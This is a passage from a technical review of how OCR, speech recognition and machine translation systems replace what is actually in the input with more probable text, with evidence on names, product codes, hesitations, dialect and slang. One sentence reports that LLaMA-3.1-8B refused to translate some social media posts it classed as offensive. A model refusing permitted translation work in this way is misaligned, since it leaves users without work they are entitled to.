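These substitutions meet the first two conditions for overriding, since the input was clear and the output departed from it. Gardella and colleagues infer the third, that the model drifted toward more probable names, but they don't compare how common the original and substituted names are. Their error analysis is also qualitative, so it shows that VLMs change names in real archives but not how often.

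### Product codes

A product code has no similar, more common string for a model's prior to favor. In the probe of single highlighted words, Qwen3-VL-4B never turned a random string back into the original word. If rewriting text into something more plausible were the only source of error, systems should read codes correctly. Lee and colleagues tested this on 150 real product-compliance documents by asking each system to list the 10-character product codes.

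Some VLMs worked directly from the page images. In the other arrangement, an OCR system first transcribed the pages, and a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then found the codes in the transcript. Lee and colleagues scored the lists by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed codes that are correct) with recall (the share of the document's codes that the system listed):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

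A code with one wrong character counts as wrong.

| System | Who finds the codes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Claude, from a transcript | 99.1% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Claude, from a transcript | 98.4% |
| docTR | Claude, from a transcript | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | The same model, from the image | 93.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Claude, from a transcript | 93.5% |
| Tesseract | Claude, from a transcript | 86.4% |
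| Gemma4-E2B | The same model, from the image | 77.6% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Claude, from a transcript | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | The same model, from the image | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | The same model, from the image | 35.3% |

The median was 93.5% for the two-step systems and 68.6% for the direct ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to separating reading from understanding. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison is uneven because Claude is a much larger model than any of the VLMs that worked directly. A small model can lose points by overlooking a code or listing the wrong kind of number, even if it reads every character correctly.

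Comparing the two-step systems with one another is fairer, because Claude did the searching for all of them. In that comparison, two document VLMs, MinerU and LightOnOCR, beat both traditional programs, so a language prior doesn't necessarily interfere with copying codes.

A system is less likely to rewrite a code than a name, but it can still misread one. If it reads each character correctly 99% of the time, independently of the rest, it gets a whole 10-character code right only about 90% of the time, and a 64-character key about half the time. Context can't help it recover a smudged character either. A reader can infer the "c" in "the sky was clear" from the rest of the sentence, but has to read the "S" in B0CNSR37BD from the image. However, a wrong code is often easier to catch than a wrong surname, because it may well match no product.

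### Rare words in speech

In speech recognition, it is harder to tell whether plausibility has overridden the input, because a recording doesn't show how words are spelled. A recognizer that writes "Bessie" for a woman who spells her name "Bessy" hasn't overridden the audio, since the two spellings sound the same. A recognizer may also get a name wrong because the name was too rare in its training data for it to learn which letters match the sounds.

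In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) measured how speech recognizers' errors grow as words get rarer. They wanted to know how far one can trust recognizers to check synthetic speech, so they first tested them on human recordings. The table shows how many words OWSM v3.1, an open model similar to Whisper, failed to transcribe in 500 audiobook sentences and 200 recordings from FLEURS, a collection of read sentences with more names and numbers.

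| Frequency of the word in English | Missed in audiobooks | Missed in FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
| At least 32 per million words | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 3 to 32 per million | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 to 3 per million | 8.9% | 27.0% |
| Less than 0.3 per million | 32.9% | 66.7% |

The trend is steep, although the last FLEURS figure is based on only 60 words and the rare words in both sets include archaic and foreign words as well as names.

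A strong prior is probably not the main reason that recognizers miss rare words. The recognizer wav2vec 2.0 uses CTC and ran without a language model, so its prior should be weak. It still missed 30.3% of the rarest audiobook words, almost as many as Whisper (31.8%) and OWSM (32.9%). Many of the misses seem to occur because the recognizer hasn't learned how the word is spelled.

The comparison isn't decisive, because recognizers with equal error totals can make different mistakes. One might garble a name while another replaces it with a familiar word. Still, the audio was often clear enough to identify the word. For 54% of the words that OWSM missed in the audiobooks, Whisper or wav2vec 2.0 wrote the correct word from the same recording, although some of those may have been guesses from context.

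### When a name turns into ordinary words

The wrong word is often the best clue that plausibility has overridden the input. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) found that a recognizer turned the English place name Eccleshill into "a cool little" and the Sikh term "Akalis" into "colleagues". On one recording in *KeyASRBench* (2026), a test of whether recognizers preserve key phrases, three systems changed the product name "Claude Code" to "Cloud Code".

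| Spoken | Written | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bessy | Bessie | The sound fits both spellings |
| Font (a street) | Bont | Mishearing, since "Bont" is hardly more expected |
| Eccleshill | a cool little | Overriding, probably made easier by ignorance of the name |
| Claude Code | Cloud Code | Overriding |

The last case is the clearest, because three other systems transcribed the same recording correctly. The audio must therefore have contained enough information to distinguish "Claude" from "cloud", which is a much more common word.

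A speech recognizer can override the audio because a name is unfamiliar, as when it transcribes "Eccleshill" as "a cool little". A person who had never heard of the place might misspell it as "Eckleshill", but would be unlikely to hear "a cool little". A recognizer that has rarely encountered the name gives it a prior close to zero, so it outputs a familiar phrase that sounds roughly similar. Anyone trying to fix the problem has to choose between training the system on the name and reducing the weight of its prior on everything else.

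### Street names and unfamiliar voices

Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, asked 78 people to record the names of 29 San Francisco boulevards, each in a sentence such as "I'm on Alemany". They checked that the speakers had pronounced the names recognizably, then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong, even though the scoring accepted alternatives that sound the same, such as "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez".

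Whisper-Large got 27% of the names wrong, although its overall word error rate was 14%. Across all the models, accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for everyone else. An unfamiliar accent makes the sound a poorer match for the correct name, so the prior has more influence on the output. Whisper models of various sizes averaged only about 24% accuracy on a second set of 360 street names from 12 American cities, read by 97 people who all had a primary language other than English.

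A wrong street name often leads to a real but different place. Zhou and colleagues looked up Whisper-Base's transcripts on a map and found that they led to places an average driving distance of 1.26 miles from the intended street for English-only speakers and 2.4 miles for the others. Those averages include names the model got right and leave out the 9% of recordings whose transcripts matched no location on the map.

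Zhou and colleagues then tried to find out what the models were missing. If a model accepted a prompt, they first used it to tell the model to expect an address. These models output street names more often, but hardly ever got better at producing the right one. The two-factor formula predicts this result, because the prompt makes a street name more probable without favoring any particular street.

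When the prompt instead listed all 29 names, average accuracy reached 76%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to confusion between similar-sounding names. That is a poor explanation on its own, because few of the boulevards sound alike (the list includes Turk, Sloat, Geary and O'Shaughnessy). The models probably also made poor use of the list.

Further training gave better evidence that the errors came from unfamiliarity with the names. Zhou and colleagues trained Whisper-Base on fewer than 1,000 synthetic clips of the same street names in varied pronunciations. Accuracy more than doubled for people whose primary languages did not include English, and rose by 60% for multilingual speakers whose primary languages included it. When the synthetic clips contained other street names, overall accuracy barely changed, ending at 46%, although it still improved for the speakers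 the original model had transcribed least accurately. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning the particular names.

Everyday names in clear speech are much easier. The eleven dictation systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested wrote between 81% and 95% of name words correctly, but the scripts used names such as Maria and Notion, and one person read them all. Much of the gap between names and other words came from recordings that were whispered or had a fan running. In the quiet recordings, no system had a statistically clear gap, and for Whisper and Qwen3-ASR the gap shrank from 6.5 points to under 2. The quiet set had only 123 name words, so the test could have missed a moderate gap. Still, the pattern is consistent with a prior that causes errors mainly when the sound is weak. If so, many of these errors were reasonable guesses.

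The same test included 276 numbers written as digits in the script. Qwen3-ASR wrote 68% of them as words, such as "seven" for "7". This can be a nuisance in an invoice, but it doesn't override the input, because the value is the same and both forms sound identical.

### Names in translation

A translator has to copy some names and replace others. The Italian edition of *The Catcher in the Rye* is called *Il giovane Holden* ("Young Holden"), a title no one could work out from the English words. A system that translates the title word for word lacks the accepted name. If anything, it follows its input too closely, which is the opposite of overriding it.

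Conia, Li and colleagues organized a competition in translating sentences that contain names of books, films, foods and places (*SemEval-2025 Task 2*, 2025). They built a benchmark of more than 50,000 manually translated sentences, in which the translated names can differ greatly from word-for-word translations. Systems translated from English into 10 languages (Abubakar, Abdulkadir and colleagues, *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, 2025). The m-ETA score measures how accurately a system translates the names, and COMET estimates the quality of the whole translation.

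The two scores can diverge widely. *VerbaNexAI at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Peña Gnecco, Martinez Santos and Puertas) reports an English-to-Spanish system with a COMET score of 87.09, which would have looked good on its own, but an m-ETA of only 24.62. The system's overall score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 38.38, which put it last of 34.

Most of these errors appear to come from missing knowledge. In *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation*, Xu gave language models the names from Wikidata, a public database, and raised name accuracy by up to 63 points over the baselines. If the models had known the accepted names and overridden them, supplying the names should have helped much less.

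*CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) found that a model given the correct information about a name could still mistranslate it, so its system had the model review and revise its first draft. A lack of information can't explain these errors, because the answer was in the prompt. The model may have assigned a higher probability to its own version, or it may have failed to connect the information with the right words in the sentence.

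Names that only need to be copied provide a cleaner test, because the translator doesn't have to know anything about them. *Towards English - Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (2026) examined translations of English legal text into Mizo, a language of northeastern India. The reference translations copied 842 names, case numbers, dates and similar items letter for letter. A fine-tuned version of the translation model NLLB copied 814 of them exactly (96.7%), left out 13 and altered 15.

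Several of the alterations moved toward a more standard form. The model changed "District Councils" to "District Council", which can change which body the text refers to. It also replaced the court's wording, "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973", with the statute's official title, "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973". These are clear cases of overriding, at a rate of less than 2%, in a setting where the correct answer was on the page.

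## Slips, hesitations and dialect in speech transcripts

Speech recognizers change much more than names. Speakers choose the wrong word, hesitate, start again and drop endings, and written language usually omits most of this. When a transcript lacks an "um" that the speaker said, the prior may have outweighed the audio, or the recognizer may have learned from transcripts that someone had already cleaned of such sounds.

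These explanations involve different factors of Shannon's formula. A strong prior makes "I um think so" improbable as text. Training on tidied transcripts does this too, but it also teaches the network to associate recordings that contain an "um" with the text "I think so", so the sound hardly counts as evidence against the shorter text. One remedy, subtracting the internal language model, changes only the prior.

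### Slips of the tongue

Alderete and colleagues ran WhisperX, a version of Whisper adapted to long recordings, on their 5,300 slips from podcasts. Some are word slips, such as "username" said for "password". Others are sound slips, such as "about" pronounced with the vowel of "Mitt" in a sentence that later mentions Mitt Romney.

| Kind of slip | Intended word written | Spoken form written | Neither |
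|---|---|---|---|
| Sound slip | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Word slip | 43% | 31% | 26% |

The first two columns add up to their headline accuracy, which is 83% for sound slips and 74% for word slips. Their sorting program makes too many mistakes for the 2% to be very reliable.

Ordinary spelling can hardly show a mispronunciation, so the 81% is weak evidence of overriding. A court reporter who heard "about" with the wrong vowel would also write "about". Sound slips are a fair test only when they produce a different word, as when "horse" comes out as "house".

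Word slips are a better test, and WhisperX wrote the intended word more often than the spoken one. But "password" sounds nothing like "username", so the prior would have to outweigh very strong evidence to replace one with the other. A simpler explanation in many cases is that the speaker corrected the slip aloud. One speaker said "there's a mov-, book talking about", breaking off "movies" to say "book". A transcript with "book" and no "mov-" has dropped a fragment and copied a word the speaker said, but the sorting program may well have counted it as a correction by WhisperX.

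The detailed results fit this explanation. WhisperX wrote the intended word 43 percentage points more often when speakers broke off a word slip than when they finished it, and 11 points more often when they corrected a word slip than when they did not. Alderete and colleagues suggest instead that a broken-off word provides less evidence for the wrong word, so the recognizer relies more on context. Both effects probably contribute. The clearest cases of overriding would be word slips that the speaker finished and never corrected, like "username", but the paper gives no separate figure for those.

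### Hesitations and the next word

In *UMAI*, Kim (2026) examined the internals of Qwen3-ASR, a current open speech recognizer, to find out why it omits fillers. The model transcribed only 6.6% of the "uh"s and "um"s in the reference transcripts for meeting recordings, and 22.9% on a test set in which one speaker reads conversational transcripts aloud.

Kim then made the model follow the reference transcript step by step and looked at 559 places where the speaker said a filler. The model usually ranked the filler second or third, behind the word that came after it. To see how this ranking arose, Kim applied the model's output layer to its earlier layers, using the 490 fillers that were followed by a word.

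| Layer (of 28) | Median rank of the filler | Median rank of the next word | Filler ranked ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 194 | 3,767 | 81% |
| 18 | 69 | 675 | 71% |
| 19 | 11 | 65 | 65% |
| 28 | 3 | 1 | 29% |

At layer 17 both tokens rank far from the top, so the 81% there doesn't represent a decision that later layers reversed. But if the sound had been lost before it reached the decoder, the filler probably wouldn't rank third at the output.

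Kim also built a classifier that inserts missing fillers, using only numbers recorded while the recognizer runs as usual. It raised the share of spoken fillers that appear in the meeting transcripts from 6.6% to 74.0%, and 93% of the fillers in the resulting transcripts were correct. Because the classifier uses the audio encoder as well as the decoder, and Kim fitted it to labelled examples, it can't show exactly where in the recognizer the fillers are lost. But it does show that the recognizer's internal states contain the information that its transcripts omit.

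The method did not recover cut-off words or repetitions. When a speaker breaks off a word, the first token Qwen3-ASR writes belongs to a complete word, such as "probably" or "paper". This is more serious than dropping an "um", because the transcript contains a word the speaker never finished. When a speaker repeats a word, the audio raises the repeated word from 13th to 2nd among the model's candidates, but the word that comes after the repetition ranks first.

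*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* tested how much of this comes from the training transcripts by training versions of Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and cleaned transcripts. When between 15% and 85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the models wrote some hesitations and omitted others, and the user had no way to control which. At 10% verbatim, the F1 score for disfluencies was 2%. Versions trained on the same mixture, but with a tag marking each transcript as verbatim or cleaned, scored around 80%. The untagged model therefore had enough verbatim examples to learn from, but nothing to indicate which convention applied.

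Whisper's original training data mix the two conventions without labelling which one each transcript follows. When the researchers drew ten candidate transcripts for each recording of disfluent meeting speech, the two most different candidates typically differed in 15.1% of their characters. For clean audiobooks, the figure was 0%.

### Learners' grammar and children's misreadings

Correcting a learner's grammar in a transcript changes what the speaker appears to know, while dropping an "um" rarely does. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested five recognizers on 22 learners who each told a story about two people mixing up their suitcases. McGuire set four recognizers to keep disfluencies and gave the fifth, Whisper, a prompt containing "um" and "uh" because it has no such setting.

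| System | Fillers written, relative to 157 spoken | Repetitions kept (of 40) | Accuracy on revised phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 98.7% | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| RevAI | 96.8% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Speechmatics | 84.1% | 65.0% | 77.4% |
| Deepgram | 71.3% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Whisper | 40.8% | 62.5% | 80.5% |

The filler column compares totals, so a filler the recognizer wrongly added can offset one it missed. In some recordings, AssemblyAI and RevAI wrote up to 2.5 times as many fillers as the speaker said. AssemblyAI wrote nearly the right number of fillers overall but removed most repetitions, so a system that keeps one kind of disfluency may still delete another.

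Without the prompt, Whisper also corrected the learners' grammar. One learner said "there is the uh stars" and "they pick up the wrong suitcase". Whisper wrote "there are stars" and "they picked up the wrong suitcase". With the prompt, the same model transcribed both phrases as the learner had said them. The audio was therefore clear enough for Whisper to transcribe the errors, and the version without the prompt is a good example of plausibility overriding the input. McGuire doesn't count such corrections, so it is unclear how common they are.

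In *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts*, Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) used Whisper to transcribe 71 Dutch pupils reading a story aloud, then compared the transcripts with the story. This found only 31% of the pupils' mistakes, and 46% of the mistakes it reported were false alarms. Gao and colleagues note that recognizers based on CTC identify reading mistakes better but are less accurate overall. One would expect this if Whisper's stronger prior helps with correctly read words and hides some of the misread ones.

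A low error rate is easy to misread in this task because the system can have the passage in advance. *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (Smith, Yee and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that ignores the audio and submits the passage as the transcript. The table shows word error rates for this baseline and for a medium-sized Whisper model. The adult speakers had conditions that affect speech, such as Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy.

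| Method | Children aged 5 to 9 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the passage, ignore the audio | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Whisper as released | 9.7% | 27.4% |
| Whisper with the passage as a prompt | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Whisper with further training | 8.9% | 14.9% |
| Whisper with further training and the passage | 4.0% | 5.8% |

For the adults, copying the passage beats every version of Whisper in the table, although it can't detect a single misreading.

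Giving Whisper the passage also makes it more likely to transcribe the expected word when the reader says a different one. In Smith and colleagues' results for children, the further-trained model detected 73.6% of the words that a child had replaced with another when it didn't have the passage, but only 51.0% when it did. Its F1 for these substitutions still rose from 42% to 55%, because it raised far fewer false alarms. A teacher might well prefer fewer false alarms, but the model would give more children credit for reading "house" instead of "horse".

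### Getting Whisper to write every word

The easiest way to get a verbatim transcript from Whisper is to give it a prompt full of hesitations. The prompt functions more as earlier text whose style Whisper continues than as an instruction, so hesitations in it make further hesitations more probable.

Prompting Whisper to include fillers can also make it invent text. With no prompt, Whisper wrote 2.5% as many fillers as McGuire's learners had said. When McGuire first tried the prompt "um, uh", Whisper inserted a clause about picking the right suitcase into one story and got stuck in a loop on another. With the prompt "include filler words um uh", it ended a learner's story with a YouTube-style farewell that included "i'll see you in the next one". These additions are hallucinations, like the text Whisper produces over silence.

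The best prompt, "man woman suitcase city um uh", raised the figure for fillers to 40.8%. McGuire chose it after trying several on the same recordings, and it includes words from the story, so it would probably work less well on new material.

Gao and colleagues prompted Whisper with text full of artificial reading mistakes. Their program turned the Dutch sentence "het is zondag" ("it is Sunday") into "h het it is zon zondag". The best prompt used sentences from an unrelated text, with three mistakes for every word. It raised the share of mistakes found from 31% to 65% and lowered the word error rate from 9.4% to 8.1%. To limit invented text, Gao and colleagues used the unprompted transcript whenever the prompted one was more than 20% longer or 5% shorter than the story.

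Most of the gain came from false starts and other extra words, for which F1 rose from 27% to 67%. For misread words, F1 fell slightly, from 48% to 45%. The prompt contains fragments and leads Whisper to write more of them, but it doesn't stop the model from replacing a misread word with the right one. A prompt made from the story itself, with one mistake per word, raised F1 for misread words to 63%. But Whisper sometimes copied prompts of this kind too closely, writing the artificial "lekkke" where the child had said "lekke".

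Gao and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to revise Whisper's transcript. The model received the story and the output of a CTC recognizer, both aligned word by word. F1 rose to 75% for misread words and 73% overall. The CTC recognizer probably accounts for part of the improvement, because it has a weaker prior and is more likely to leave a misread word in place.

Training gives more reliable control than prompting. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* added special tokens to Whisper's vocabulary to mark a transcript as verbatim or cleaned, then trained on recordings that had both versions. In one experiment, the researchers froze the rest of the network and trained only the numbers that represent these tokens. Although the verbatim training transcripts were all in English, the F1 for disfluencies in German rose from 10% to 79%. Training the whole model raised it to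 94%. The frozen network had learned nothing new about sound, so it could already represent the hesitations, and the tokens only changed whether it wrote them down.

Verbatim training transcripts are expensive to make by hand. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label hesitations in learners' speech, and reports that training Whisper on these detailed labels improved its verbatim transcripts. But Gemini may leave out a hesitation or tidy a phrase, and Whisper would then learn to do the same.

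### Two features of African American English

African American English has its own rules of pronunciation and grammar. A speaker who follows them has said what they meant to say and hasn't made a slip. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) measured how two of the dialect's features affect speech recognition.

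Consonant cluster reduction drops the last consonant of a cluster at the end of a word, so "test" sounds like "tes". Many varieties of English do this to some extent. The null copula is the absence of "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Speakers leave the word out only in the present tense, and only where mainstream English allows a contraction, as in "She's happy".

Mojarad and Tang tested five recognizers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 speakers. Two were Kaldi systems, which have separate acoustic and language models. Two were wav2vec 2.0 systems, which use CTC and ran without a language model. The fifth was Whisper's smallest English model. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of getting a word exactly right when the speaker pronounces the whole cluster with the odds when the speaker reduces it. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

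| System | Overall word error rate | Rise with a null copula (points) | Odds ratio for full clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training | 56.4% | 9.7 | 2.14 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 | 2.16 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 | 1.93 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 | 1.56 |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 11.7 | 1.23 |

The null copula raised the error rate of the whole utterance by about 10 to 14 points. Reduced clusters mostly affected the word they occurred in, and raised the utterance's error rate by at most 3.2 points. In most systems, that rise disappeared when Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance only once.

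They had suspected that the two features together might do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, because an error on one word removes context that the recognizer needs for the next. They found no such compounding in the main analysis of any system, but their estimates are not precise enough to rule it out. The confidence intervals allow a combined effect up to about four points larger than the sum, or eight points smaller.

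The cluster results also depend on unreliable labels. A program labelled whether each speaker had reduced a cluster, and its labels matched one human annotator's on 64% of a sample and another's on 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 60%. Random labelling errors usually make an effect look smaller, so the true effect of cluster reduction may be larger than the results show.

### Are dialect errors a form of overriding?

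Whether a speech recognizer has overridden a speaker's dialect depends on what it writes, and error rates are a poor guide because the reference transcripts treat dropped sounds and dropped words differently. They use the standard spelling "test" whether or not the speaker pronounces the final "t", but they omit "is" when the speaker leaves it out.

| Spoken | Written | Scored as | Overriding? |
|---|---|---|---|
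| "tes" for "test" | test | Correct | No, this is the usual spelling of the word |
| "tes" for "test" | tes | Error | No, the output follows the sound |
| "She happy" | She happy | Correct | No |
| "She happy" | She is happy | Error | Yes |

In an informal look at the outputs, Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often transcribed "test" and "that" as "tes" and "dat", while Kaldi and Whisper more often produced the standard form or a different word. Some of wav2vec 2.0's errors on reduced consonant clusters therefore follow the speaker's pronunciation instead of overriding it.

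One possible reason the null copula raises error rates is that recognizers insert the missing "is" or "are". Mojarad and Tang did not check this, as they scored whole utterances rather than the place where the word would have been. The size of the effect is compatible with insertion. One extra word adds 11 to 13 percentage points to the error rate of an eight- or nine-word utterance, and an inserted "are" would add 33 in a short one like "They almost alike".

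Other results suggest that insertion isn't the whole explanation. A null copula also made all five systems less likely to correctly transcribe a word with a consonant cluster elsewhere in the utterance. An extra "is" wouldn't cause that by itself. Perhaps speakers omit the copula more often when they talk quickly or casually. Differences in sound quality may also contribute, because the recordings date from 1966 to 2019 and utterances with a null copula are spread unevenly among them. Omitting the copula also shortens the utterance, so each error raises the error rate more. If a recognizer gets "happy" wrong, the error rate is 33% for "She is happy" but 50% for "She happy".

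The comparison between systems also leaves it unclear whether a strong prior is responsible. If it were, the null copula should harm transcription less in wav2vec 2.0, which ran without a language model, than in Whisper, but the harm was about the same. However, wav2vec 2.0's prior may not be weak. Mojarad and Tang cite work by Robertson, Penn and Dunbar which found that wav2vec 2.0 depends on predictable text more than a system with an explicit language model does. Mojarad and Tang propose comparing matched systems with and without an external language model, which would be a better test.

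In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) trained recognizers on audiobooks, using four pretrained speech models, and tested them on interviews with speakers of African American English and on speech from young white speakers of mainstream American English. On the African American interviews, the recognizers often spelled words by their sound, writing "an" for "and" 207 times and "dat" for "that" 69 times. They also inserted the ending "-s" 1,268 times, compared with 711 times for the mainstream speakers. African American English can omit this ending, as in "she walk". Chang and colleagues conclude that the recognizers reproduced the pronunciation but normalized the grammar.

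The evidence that the recognizers normalize speakers' grammar is weaker than it looks. The matched African American sample was 4.02 hours long and the mainstream sample 3.33. If the counts of inserted "-s" come from these samples, the recognizers inserted it about 1.5 times as often per hour for the African American speakers. The average word error rate for these speakers was also about 1.4 times as high (44.3% against 31.8%), so most of the extra insertions could reflect a higher error rate overall. Counting only the insertions where the speaker had left out an expected "-s" would be more convincing.

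Both papers build on a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found that five commercial recognizers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to Mojarad and Tang, the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases. This points to the acoustic models, because identical phrases have the same prior and differ only in sound. The comparison can't measure the effect of grammatical differences, because it holds the words constant. Chang and colleagues report that the study also found that language models gave a lower probability to sentences without the copula.

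Language models may also contribute to errors on the habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly. "She be working" means she usually works. Mojarad and Tang describe a 2020 study by Martin and Tang in which two recognizers made more errors on this "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be". A recognizer could turn "be comin'" into "became", which changes a habit into a single past event. The dropped "g" probably makes the audio a poorer match for "coming", and the language model then scores the more familiar word sequence higher.

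The racial gap probably arises mostly because systems fail to match unfamiliar pronunciation to the right words. Overriding the input plausibly causes some of the grammatical errors, but none of these studies shows how often.

### When the transcript is in another variety

Some dialects have no standard spelling, so it is hard even to define a faithful transcript. Swiss German speakers usually write formal text in Standard German, and collections of Swiss German speech often pair the recordings with Standard German transcripts. Someone from Bern might say "I bi z Bärn gsi" ("I was in Bern"), and the transcript would be "Ich bin in Bern gewesen". When a recognizer trained on such pairs writes the standard sentence, it is doing what it was trained to do, which is close to translation.

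A weaker prior would not make this recognizer write dialect, because it has learned to match dialect sounds with standard words. It would need different training transcripts. Whether the standard wording counts as an error depends on the user. It suits someone who wants subtitles, but not a linguist studying how people in Bern form the past tense.

Current recognizers also do badly on some Arabic dialects. Mansoor and colleagues played 20 Emirati clips to their eleven dictation systems, and the systems' word error rates ranged from 48.8% to 61.8%. Fourteen of the clips had error rates above 30% in all eleven systems. Specifying the regional variety, where the provider offered that option, changed almost nothing.

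These figures combine at least three kinds of mismatch with the reference. A system may have misrecognized the word, spelled a correct dialect word differently from the reference, or replaced a dialect word with its Modern Standard Arabic equivalent. Only the last is normalization, and Mansoor and colleagues don't separate the three. Scoring each clip against both a dialect transcript and a standard one would help distinguish them, as Toyin and colleagues did with verbatim and cleaned transcripts of stuttered speech.

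Sometimes the writing system changes. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are very similar, but Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. Qwen3-ASR transcribed 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in Devanagari, even though Mansoor and colleagues had selected Urdu. This went against the user's choice of language, but it didn't quite override the input, because the audio alone may not show which script is right.

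## Non-standard and improbable text in translation

A transcript can keep the misspelling "recieve" by copying the letters on the page. A French translation can't, because the French word is "recevoir". Spelling it correctly hides the writer's mistake, and leaving "recieve" in a French sentence puzzles the reader. Writing "recevior" shows the reader that the source had an error, but the translator has made up the French misspelling.

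Overriding is harder to define in translation than in transcription. We can check whether a transcript departs from the input by comparing letters, but translation changes nearly all the letters, so someone has to decide beforehand which features of the source to keep. Meaning is almost always one of them. Whether to keep spelling, dialect and tone depends on what the translation is for.

### Five ways to treat an odd form

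*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) distinguishes five actions a translator can take when a social media post contains something non-standard.

| Action | What the translator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize | Translates the standard form | "rn" becomes the French for "right now" |
| Copy | Leaves the form unchanged | "#WorldCup" stays "#WorldCup" |
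| Transfer | Finds a non-standard equivalent | "LOL" becomes "MDR", for *mort de rire* ("dead from laughing") |
| Omit | Skips it | A username disappears |
| Censor | Picks a milder expression | A French vulgarism for a miserable wake-up becomes "a rough awakening" |

They took the first three from the instructions given to human translators for four datasets. None of those instructions call for omission or censorship, but translation systems do both.

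The datasets often differ. RoCS-MT contains English Reddit comments translated into French and other languages, and FooTweets contains English tweets about the 2014 football World Cup translated into German. MMTC and PFSMB contain French posts translated into English.

| In the source | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Normalize | Normalize | Normalize | Normalize |
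| Stretched word ("gooooaaaal") | Normalize | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Acronym ("TBH") | Normalize | Normalize | Transfer | Transfer |
| Self-censored swearing ("f*ck") | Normalize | Normalize | Normalize | Transfer |

For "gooooaaaal", a translator following the RoCS-MT rules would write the plain French "but", while one following the FooTweets rules might write "Toooor" in German. FooTweets was created to study sentiment, so its translations needed to keep the excitement. RoCS-MT gave translators a cleaned-up version of the English, on the grounds that recreating each oddity would involve too many arbitrary choices.

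RoCS-MT and FooTweets expand an acronym unless the result would sound unnatural. "TBH" therefore becomes the equivalent of "to be honest", but "LOL" stays abbreviated because hardly anyone writes "laughing out loud". MMTC and PFSMB use the target language's own acronym.

Normalizing "f*ck" means translating it as the full swearword. This makes the spelling more standard but also makes the post ruder than its writer chose. Only PFSMB's guidelines call for similar self-censorship in the translation.

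All four datasets correct misspellings, which is sensible for tweets but not for *Flowers for Algernon*, where the misspellings are deliberate. A French translator has to invent a misspelling for "progris riport", something like "raport de progrè", but a system that followed any of these guidelines would write "rapport de progrès".

The preference for clean output goes back to a time when researchers mostly worried that odd spellings would make translation systems fail. Li, Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, describe a competition in which 11 teams translated Reddit comments between English and French or Japanese. The organizers treated misspellings, slang and swearing as noise that a system should withstand. The winning team added artificial noise to the source side of its training data, which teaches a system to translate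 "recieve" just as it translates "receive". Most users would want that, but the misspelling then no longer affects the output. However, human judges sometimes disagreed with the automatic scores because they preferred systems that produced colloquial expressions.

### Telling the model which rules apply

Nishimwe and colleagues tested whether a prompt can control these choices. They gave three fairly small language models either no guidelines or the guidelines of one of the four datasets, then scored the translations with COMET, which compares each translation with the source and a human reference. They ignored differences of less than 0.5 points.

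Two of the models were uninformative, so the conclusions rest mainly on Gemma-2-9B. Tower-7B, which its developers had tuned for translation, gained at most 0.6 points and hardly changed its wording. LLaMA-3.1-8B generally did worse with guidelines, by up to 6 points on FooTweets, partly because it refused to translate some posts it classed as offensive.

| Test set | Gemma with the matching guidelines | Gemma with other guidelines |
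|---|---|---|
| RoCS-MT | Best, but only 0.21 points above no guidelines | All lowered the score, and PFSMB's lowered it most |
| FooTweets | Second best | PFSMB's gave the best score |
| MMTC | Best | All raised the score, by up to about 9 points |
| PFSMB | Second best, by a negligible margin | MMTC's gave the best score |

Matching guidelines made almost no difference on RoCS-MT because Gemma already normalized most things without being told to. This is the experiment's best evidence that Gemma defaults to standard language. The 9-point gain on MMTC is less informative because many MMTC tweets begin with a list of usernames, and Gemma left most of them out until the guidelines told it to keep them.

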